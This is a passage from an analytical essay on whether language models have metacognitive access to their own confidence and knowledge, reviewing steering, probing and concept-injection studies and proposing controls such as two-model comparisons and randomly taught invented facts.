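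Kumaran and colleagues measured effects in log-odds, the scale the abstention model uses. Each unit of steering moved the first mediator by 0.11, and each unit of the mediator changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15. The product is about −0.55, or 67.1% of steering's total effect of −0.82. The policy route accounted for 26.2%, and some direct effect remained. The parts do not sum exactly because probabilities are not a linear function of log-odds. The researchers conclude that steering works mainly by shifting confidence and leaves the policy largely unchanged.

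However, the first mediator is the change in *m*, and *m* almost defines the outcome. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when *m* was below zero. Finding that steering changes abstention through *m* is therefore close to finding that it does so by changing the probability of abstaining. The 67.1% would be about confidence only if the mediator excluded that probability.

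Between the two extremes of steering, the share of questions that Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering added answers without changing the others, Gemma got about 51% of the added ones right, so the questions it had declined were only slightly harder for it than those it had already answered. Steering greatly changed how many questions Gemma answered but did little to separate those it knew from those it did not, which looks like the shift in criterion in the first table.

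That doesn't rule out a change in confidence. Adding the same amount of confidence to every question has the same effect as lowering the cut-off by that amount, so adding a single vector to every question can't easily distinguish a change in confidence from a change in the cut-off. Lak and colleagues could distinguish them because silencing the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the relation between waiting time and accuracy without changing the average wait. The equivalent for Gemma would be to remove the variation along the supposed confidence direction and test whether its abstentions were no longer related to its accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues took the vector from prompts that offered abstention because steering vectors are usually built in the setting where they will be used. Building it from the first phase would lose that match but remove the abstention option from the contrast.

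### Thresholds and spoken confidence

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to judge their confidence silently and to abstain if it fell below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted when it abstained. The standardised effects were 1.09 for confidence and 1.03 for the threshold.

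The model did not simply compare the two numbers. The fitted rule gives the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent and question difficulty, which mattered little, left out. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a slope of 1 and no offset. With a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%. A strict-sounding instruction may make abstaining more attractive in general, while a strong answer competes against it. Two tendencies that add together would produce this kind of rule without any comparison between a confidence and a threshold.

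The choice of models and prompts also affects how far the results generalize. The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Gemma hardly responded to the threshold prompt used for the other models, so they tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Selecting models and prompts that produce abstentions is reasonable for studying how abstention works once it occurs, but it weakens the claim that different models have converged on the same solution.

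The best evidence for a signal beyond the strength of an answer comes from the models' verbal ratings. These ratings were worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, and correlated with it at only 0.3 to 0.4. Yet in all four models they helped predict abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for calibrated confidence. The researchers think the models may evaluate their answers separately from producing them, which would suggest a second-order signal, but they say the result does not establish one.

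A public cue would have much the same effect. If an obscure-sounding question lowers the spoken rating and makes the model more cautious, the rating will predict abstention but will not predict accuracy well. Controlling for difficulty and wording makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Gemma's activations just before its answer explained 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence and 39% in its stated confidence ratings, but they predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. With both kinds of confidence controlled for, any remaining information about correctness did not help predict abstention. Gemma seems to decide whether to abstain based on a signal of how sure it is, which is a poor guide to whether it is right.

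### Reports that the input could explain

In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues asked language models to report directly on their internal activations, and claimed that models can monitor and control them. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and recorded its activations. They chose a direction in those activations and labelled each sentence by whether its activations were high or low along that direction. In a fresh conversation, the model saw sentences with their labels and had to predict the label of a new one. It did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations along that direction.

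Singh and colleagues objected that the model might be working out the labels from the sentences. Ji-An's team had found some of the directions by training a probe to separate ethical violations from acceptable actions, so a model could do well just by noticing which sentences described something wrong. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels at random before training the probe. The new direction was still a direction in the model's activations, but it no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

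Other directions came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. For these, Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the sentences' input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the model's layers process it. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did when given as many labelled examples as it had seen.

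Shuffling the labels removes the evidence for monitoring, but it does not show that monitoring is absent. A system might have access to states that matter to it but not to a randomly chosen direction, just as a person can report feeling hungry but not the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons. The classifiers show that the input was sufficient for the task. Comparing which sentences the model and the classifiers got wrong would make it clearer whether they relied on the same features.

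Singh and colleagues also examined work by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. Their models had learned in training that the capital of France is Paris, and the prompt supplied evidence for Rome. The researchers measured the strength of each belief across the model's layers, sorted the strengths into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples. Singh and colleagues gave a linear classifier only the input embeddings of "France" and "Rome", without the sentence or the conflicting evidence:

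| Model | Belief | Model's own accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Learned in training | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | Supplied by the prompt | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Learned in training | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Supplied by the prompt | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The classifier may have picked up how common a name is, since models tend to be more certain about things that appear often in their training data. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the classifier trained on a balanced selection from 450 examples and the models received 30. The classifier's result shows that the labels are partly predictable from the names, but not that a model could learn to predict them that way from 30 examples.

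Steinmetz Yalon's team also injected a vector for the rival answer, "Rome", and found that the model then reported a stronger belief in it. Singh and colleagues reply that if changing a representation changes behaviour, this shows that the representation has effects, not that the model has introspective access to it. The same objection applies to Kumaran's steering. Even if the vector encoded confidence alone, the experiment would show only that confidence affects abstention, as it also does in the simulated animals, which have no second-order state.

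### Detecting an injected concept

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models have access to their internal states. Lindsey told the models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds, added a vector for some concept to their activations on some trials, and asked what they detected. The models sometimes reported an injection when there was one and seldom when there was not. Because the prompt was the same in both kinds of trial, the reports must have depended on the activations.

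Singh and colleagues accept this but question what the models detected. An injected vector makes a model's state unusual, and the model could detect that without detecting that anyone had changed its activations. Suppose a general detector of unusual states responds to 60% of injections and 2% of normal trials. With equal numbers of each, it would be right 79% of the time. That accuracy, with so few false alarms, is the pattern that seemed to show introspection.

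To separate the two explanations, the researchers added trials that made the model's state unusual through the prompt alone, by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also called many of the prompt trials injections. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model that detected something unusual had no better answer available. The researchers therefore added a third answer, that the prompt had been manipulated. Llama 3.1 70B then performed near chance and tended to report injections, while Qwen3 32B mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had also largely reproduced the original result, failed this test too.

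These failures are consistent with a general sensitivity to oddness, but the models may also have struggled with the instructions. The sentence about the obsession was in the prompt, so a model could have identified those trials just by reading it. For the same reason, passing the test would not have shown self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues add that a system could monitor its own states and still be unable to tell where they came from. They could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, so their results are better evidence about what the method can show than about what those models can do.

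According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald found in 2026 that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept, which again suggests that they notice an anomaly but not its content. In 2025, however, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. This is good evidence of privileged access, because the models could not have guessed random weights from the question. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it.

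To tell these processes apart, researchers will probably need to trace how a model produces its report. Singh and colleagues credit Macar and colleagues (2026) with first steps toward this. Tracing should be easier in language models than in animals, because researchers can record every activation and alter any of them.

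## A control plan for a probing study

Tracing how a model produces a report is slow, so a researcher who has only a promising probe can first rule out simpler explanations, as researchers did in the animal experiments. Hampton scored each of those experiments by the rival explanations it excluded, and most of those explanations have a counterpart in probing.

| Rival explanation in animals | Counterpart in probing | Control | What each hypothesis predicts |
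|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus cues: the animal avoids certain tones | Question topic: the probe recognises topics the model does well on | Test only questions that exactly one of two models gets right, balanced within topics | Topic: AUROC of 0.5. Model-side information: above 0.5 |
| Reward history: the animal declines where answering has paid badly | Fine-tuned refusal: the probe detects a refusal that training has tied to certain questions | Leave out refused questions, and repeat the test on the model as it was before refusal training | Refusal: the probe fails both tests. Knowledge: it still works |
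| Hesitation: the animal declines after wavering | Output confidence: the probe repeats what the answer's probability already shows | Add the activations to a predictor that has the output text and probabilities | Output confidence: no gain. Further information: a gain |
| Response competition: the animal declines because no answer attracts it strongly | Logit margin: the probe detects how closely the available answers compete | Read the activations before the model sees the possible answers, and compare the probe with the margin | Competition: the probe fails before the answers appear. Stored knowledge: it already works |
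| Familiarity: a picture looks familiar | Familiarity: the model recognises a name without having the fact | Teach the model about every name equally often, but teach different facts | Familiarity: AUROC of 0.5. Knowledge: above 0.5 |

The control for reward history differs most from the version used with animals. Experimenters can delay a monkey's feedback, but they cannot undo a finished chatbot's training. They can often compare the chatbot with the model as it was before that training, since many developers release both, although the two versions differ in more than their refusals.

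The control for output confidence can have almost no effect if a researcher adds it to a probe that also takes thousands of activation values. When Kirin gave one probe 24,576 activation values and a handful of question features, the features received 0.011% of the weight in the first 170 questions, and the combined probe scored about the same as one without them. A researcher can avoid this by fitting a separate predictor to each source and then combining their scores.

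The controls for topic and familiarity need new designs.

### Two models, one set of questions

Suppose models A and B answer the same questions, and a researcher keeps only those that exactly one of them gets right. Each remaining question gives one success and one failure. Any score computed from the question alone, such as its length or how obscure it sounds, is the same for both models.

Pooled over the two models, such a score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. With *n* questions, there are *n* successes and *n* failures, which makes *n*² pairs to compare. In *n* of these pairs, the success and the failure come from the same question, so they tie. The others balance out. If the success on one question outscores the failure on another, then the success on the second must score below the failure on the first. With ties counted as half,

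AUROC = [*n*/2 + *n*(*n* − 1)/2] / *n*² = 1/2.

This holds for every question-only predictor, including ones that nobody has thought of, whereas subtracting AQE removes only what one particular predictor finds.

A probe's input also carries information about which model is answering, because the probe reads that model's activations. Suppose 100 science questions and 100 history questions remain. Model A is right on 80 of the science questions and 20 of the history questions, and model B is right on the rest. Probes trained on each model's record could learn that A does well in science and B in history. If they score A's science answers and B's history answers as 1 and everything else as 0, 160 of the two models' 200 correct answers score 1, but only 40 of their 200 wrong answers do. The AUROC is 0.80, although the probes cannot distinguish the science questions A will get wrong from those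 it will get right.

The researcher must therefore keep equal numbers of A-only and B-only questions within each topic. In this example, that means 20 of each kind in science and 20 of each kind in history. Half of the successes and half of the failures then score 1, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. However, only 80 of the 200 questions remain.

Even when the topics are balanced, their subtopics may not be. To check, the researcher can train a text classifier to predict which of the two models was right. If it scores above 0.5 on new questions from the balanced set, the topics are too coarse.

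Marking errors also matter more than usual. Suppose that two models truly agree on 80% of questions and that each mark has a 2% chance of being wrong. About 14% of the apparent disagreements will then be marking errors, so it is worth checking the kept questions by hand.

The pooled, balanced version is a proposal. Ashuach and colleagues ran the closest published experiment, which scored each model separately and did not balance topics. They trained one probe to predict a model's success from its own activations, and others to predict it from another model's activations for the same questions. Pairs of models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could often predict one model's success from signs of the other's. To remove this advantage, the researchers tested the probes only on questions where the models disagreed. They trained the probes on all questions, because a probe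 trained only on disagreements could simply reverse the other model's signal.

The table gives the results for TriviaQA, averaged over layers. The middle columns show how far the model's own probe beat the best probe on another model. The last column gives the own probe's AUROC, which is approximate because it is calculated back from the published figures.

| Model | Advantage, all questions | Advantage, disagreements | Own probe, disagreements |
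|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | 0.49 |

Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge about their success on factual questions. In mathematics, they found no such advantage.

The last column weakens the factual result, because a model's own probe can outperform the comparison probe without detecting anything. For two of the four models, the model's own probe was close to chance and scored higher only because the comparison probe did worse. The comparison probes had probably learned to treat the other model's success as evidence that the first model was also right, but when the two models disagree, the other model is right exactly when the first is wrong.

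The results are better at each model's best layer, where its own probes score roughly 0.53 to 0.61. But without balanced topics, even those scores could reflect which subjects each model is good at.

The pooled design avoids this handicap because it scores each model only with that model's own probe. The researcher uses separate questions to put the two probes' scores on a common scale, then counts how often the model that was right has the higher score. Balancing also helps, since a probe that always gives one model higher scores will be right only half the time.

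### Facts taught at random

A probe that passes the two-model test has detected something specific to the model, but that may be only familiarity. Llama's training data may contain more text about a village than Gemma's, and Llama's activations could reflect that even if Llama never learned which country the village is in.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) gives reason to take this possibility seriously. In Bielik, a family of Polish language models, activations separated familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly at every model size. As the models grew, the number of familiar athletes they were reliable about rose from 0 to 19 out of 42, but no measure of the activations' spread followed that rise. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) also treats its internal signal as a sign of familiarity, not truth.

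Names and topics also account for much of the performance of success probes. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each TriviaQA question to its names and nouns, a probe kept 75% of its above-chance performance.

Hampton considers a test of metacognition most powerful when the experimenter manipulates what the subject knows, as he did by including trials with no picture to remember. A researcher can do the same with a language model by inventing facts and teaching it a random selection of them.

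Suppose that a researcher invents 2,000 people and draws a birthplace and an employer for each at random. A coin toss decides which of the two facts the training texts will state:

| | Question about birthplace | Question about employer |
|---|---|---|
| Person whose birthplace the texts state | Taught | Not taught |
| Person whose employer the texts state | Not taught | Taught |

The model reads every name equally often. Each person supplies one taught and one untaught question, so a score based on the name alone has an AUROC of 0.5. A score based on the type of question also has an AUROC of 0.5 if the coin assigns half the people to each row. A particular combination of name and question could correlate with the teaching only by chance.

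The remaining cue is that the model will have read some names next to the words "was born in", so it could recognise that combination without being able to recall the town. Park and colleagues' experiment left a similar cue, because the model had seen half of the questions during training. The researcher can remove the cue by adding sentences that mention the untaught fact without giving it, such as "Her birthplace is in the town register".

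The researcher should then test the original probe, which was trained on ordinary trivia, on the invented people. The researcher should also train a new probe on some of these people and test it on the rest. If only the new probe succeeds, the model carries information about whether it has the fact, but the original probe was probably detecting something else.

No published study appears to combine random teaching, matched familiarity and a probe for knowledge, so the full design is also a proposal. Several studies have run parts of it:

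- Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught models about some invented people and not others. Their internal analysis measured attention to the people's names.
- *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) used 2,000 invented biographies, with names absent from GPT-2's training text. Half of the people also had a second, contradictory biography, so the comparison was between conflicting and consistent knowledge.
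- *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts by training and then probed for truth. Its probes also trained on implanted true facts, so that they could not identify a false fact merely by traces of synthetic training text.

Researchers who want ready-made material can use the invented events, with documents and questions, that Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) published in *FictionalQA*.

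A model may infer a fact it was not taught, so an untaught fact is not necessarily unknown. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave the same new label to subjects that shared an answer in a familiar relation, then taught models the labels of only some subjects. The models extended the labels to the other subjects better when a linear probe could more easily read the familiar relation before fine-tuning (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across relations). Drawing the invented answers at random removes any such pattern.

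Teaching a model new facts can also reduce its accuracy on known ones. When Dang and colleagues replaced all the known facts of one type in the training data with new ones, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sets aside a group of well-known facts and tests them after training. Any teaching experiment should include this check, because otherwise a probe's failure on ordinary trivia might only mean that the training had disrupted the model.

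### When a model errs despite having the fact

Both designs need labels for what the model knows, and a wrong answer doesn't reliably show that the model lacks the fact. Llama 3.1 8B normally gives the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, which is the accepted answer. When told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox". A probe that tracks whether Llama has the fact should still give this question a high score, but a researcher who labels the question "unknown" would count the high score as an error.

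The example comes from Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, a framework that sorts errors by whether the model has the knowledge and how certain it is. To test for knowledge, they showed the model three worked examples and collected its most likely answer and five random samples for each question. On TriviaQA, Llama got all six right for 66% of the questions and none right for 31%. The researchers set aside the few questions in between.

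They then put the known questions to the model with other prompts, some of them as ordinary as a request for accuracy. The models got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. These are errors despite knowledge, and they help to separate two things that a probe might track:

| Six answers to the standard prompt | Answer to the new prompt | Probe for having the fact | Probe for answering correctly |
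|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | High | High |
| All right | Wrong | High | Low |
| None right | Wrong | Low | Low |

Simhi and colleagues checked their labels by steering the model, reasoning that steering can bring out only knowledge the model already has. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors labeled as made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of the other errors. The difference supports the labels, but it is less independent of them than it seems. They had chosen the first group because a small change to the prompt turned a right answer into a wrong one, so almost any disturbance might turn some of those answers back. Steering with random vectors would show how many errors are corrected by disturbance alone.

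A model that gets none of its answers right may still know the fact. Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not given it in 1,000 attempts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts to eight models and found that the models could generally recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. Researchers should therefore also ask the model to judge correct and incorrect answers, and call a fact unknown only if the model can neither produce the correct answer nor recognise it.

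Davidson and colleagues' result also offers a way to test the probe. Partway through the teaching, a model may recognise the right birthplace but fail to name it. At that stage, a probe that tracks stored facts should already separate taught from untaught questions, but one that tracks whether the model can name the answer should not.

For randomly taught facts, the main analysis should compare all taught facts with all untaught facts, regardless of which ones the model learned. Dropping the facts it failed to learn would undo the randomisation, because the people whose facts remain might have shorter names or better-known birthplaces than those in the untaught group. Keeping those facts lowers the score that a perfect probe for knowledge can reach. If the model learns 80% of the taught facts, that score is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

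### The order of the controls

Cheap checks should come first, along with any check that could make the later results meaningless:

1. Check the marking by hand, and label knowledge from repeated answers.
2. Confirm that the method can find knowledge where the model certainly has it.
3. Compare the probe with predictors that use only the question or only the output, including the logit margin.
4. Test the unchanged probe on new topics and new wordings.
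5. Run the two-model test.
6. Teach random facts and repeat the test.
7. Steer the model, if the study claims that the model uses the signal.

If step 2 fails, the researcher should repair the method before continuing. The study should continue even if step 3 fails, because a text predictor can match the probe overall even though the probe would do better in the cases where two models disagree.

Before step 3, the researcher should settle on the probe, its layer and the predicted results, and set aside questions for each later test. Someone who adjusts the probe after every failure will eventually pass by luck. Researchers similarly added new parts to associative models of animal behaviour whenever the models failed to fit the data.

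### Guarding against a wrong denial

A study with this many controls can easily reject a real signal. In *Position*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) draw five principles for testing language models from animal research, and several of them guard against both rejecting a real signal and accepting a false one.

*Position* advises researchers to design controls as an opponent of their claim would. It describes chimpanzees that matched pictures with over 90% accuracy but had learned 17 separate rules instead of the general idea of matching. A probe trained on a few topics may similarly have learned a separate cue for each topic.

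Researchers should also vary the training questions. Pigeons in a matching task memorised the answers when they had 24 pictures but learned the general rule as the set grew, up to 768. If a probe fails on new material, researchers should try training it on more varied questions before concluding that the model has no general signal.

Another principle is to study the kinds of probe failure as well as the number of failures. Failure on every topic suggests something different from failure only on dates.

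Researchers should also distinguish behaviour from mechanism. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey and offer it less often as the pups grow up. Biologists can call this "functional" teaching without claiming that the adults represent what the pups know. Similarly, a researcher could report that activations predict success without saying that the model "knows that it knows".

The last principle is to "meet the organism where it is", which means giving the system a fair chance to show what it can do. The case study in *Position* shows how hard this is. GPT-4o had to infer from a chain of comparisons which of two items ranked higher. It was right 97% of the time with animals listed by size and 92% with random strings. In another version, it learned by trial and error which word to choose in each of six pairs and was then tested on new pairs of the same words. It was right 40% of the time,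 which is roughly chance. *Position* concludes that GPT-4o lacks a general ability to make such inferences.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because GPT-4o may not have treated the pairs as parts of an ordered list. A positive control, a test the system should pass if the method works, would have helped. The experimenters could have stated the order outright and kept the rest of the format. If GPT-4o had still failed, that would have suggested the format was the problem.

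A probing study needs its own positive controls. The researcher can write questions about invented people, with prompts that state the person's birthplace for half of them and mention the birthplace without naming it for the rest. If a new probe cannot distinguish the two sets of questions, its failure on taught facts is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know them. The researcher can also add an artificial signal to the activations for half the questions and find the weakest signal that the probe detects.

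The choice of layer can also hide a signal. Ashuach and colleagues found that on factual questions, a model's own probe had almost no advantage in the early layers, but the advantage grew from about layer 10 to 15 onwards. For Gemma on TriviaQA, it was 0.034 averaged over layers and 0.081 at the best layer. Choosing the layer on questions separate from the test set lets a study use the best layer without exaggerating the result.

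Small samples may be the most common cause of wrong denials. Suppose that when two models disagree on a question, the one that is right has the higher probe score 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Detecting this difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 2,200 such questions. If the models disagree on a fifth of questions, the researcher has to start with 11,000, or more if balancing discards some.

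By this standard, some existing tests are far too small. In Ashuach and colleagues' study, one pair of models disagreed on only 142 questions from GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems. At that sample size, the 95% margin of error on the share is about ±8 percentage points. A researcher who finds no effect in a sample this small should report the margin and call the result inconclusive.

### What a pass would leave undecided

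If a probe passes every test up to step 6, it predicts whether the model learned a person's birthplace, and the question, the output and familiarity do not explain the result. The activations then carry information about whether the model has the fact.

That information could be the fact itself. If a model has learned that an invented person was born in Leeds, its activations may hold something close to "Leeds" before it answers, whereas otherwise they may hold a faint mixture of many towns. A probe could learn to distinguish these cases and still pass every control in the plan, because the difference is specific to the model and depends on what it has learned. But "Leeds" is first-order content, like a monkey's memory trace, so the result would not establish a second-order state.

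The model might also not use the difference. Successful steering at step 7 would be evidence that it does, but a simple threshold on the clarity of the answer would give the same result.

Finally, results for taught facts may not hold for ordinary ones. The model learns the invented birthplaces from a few similar sentences late in training, while Charles Darwin's birth year appears in many contexts in its training data. The model may store or retrieve the two kinds of fact differently, so the original probe could track knowledge of invented people but still rely mainly on fame for questions about Darwin.
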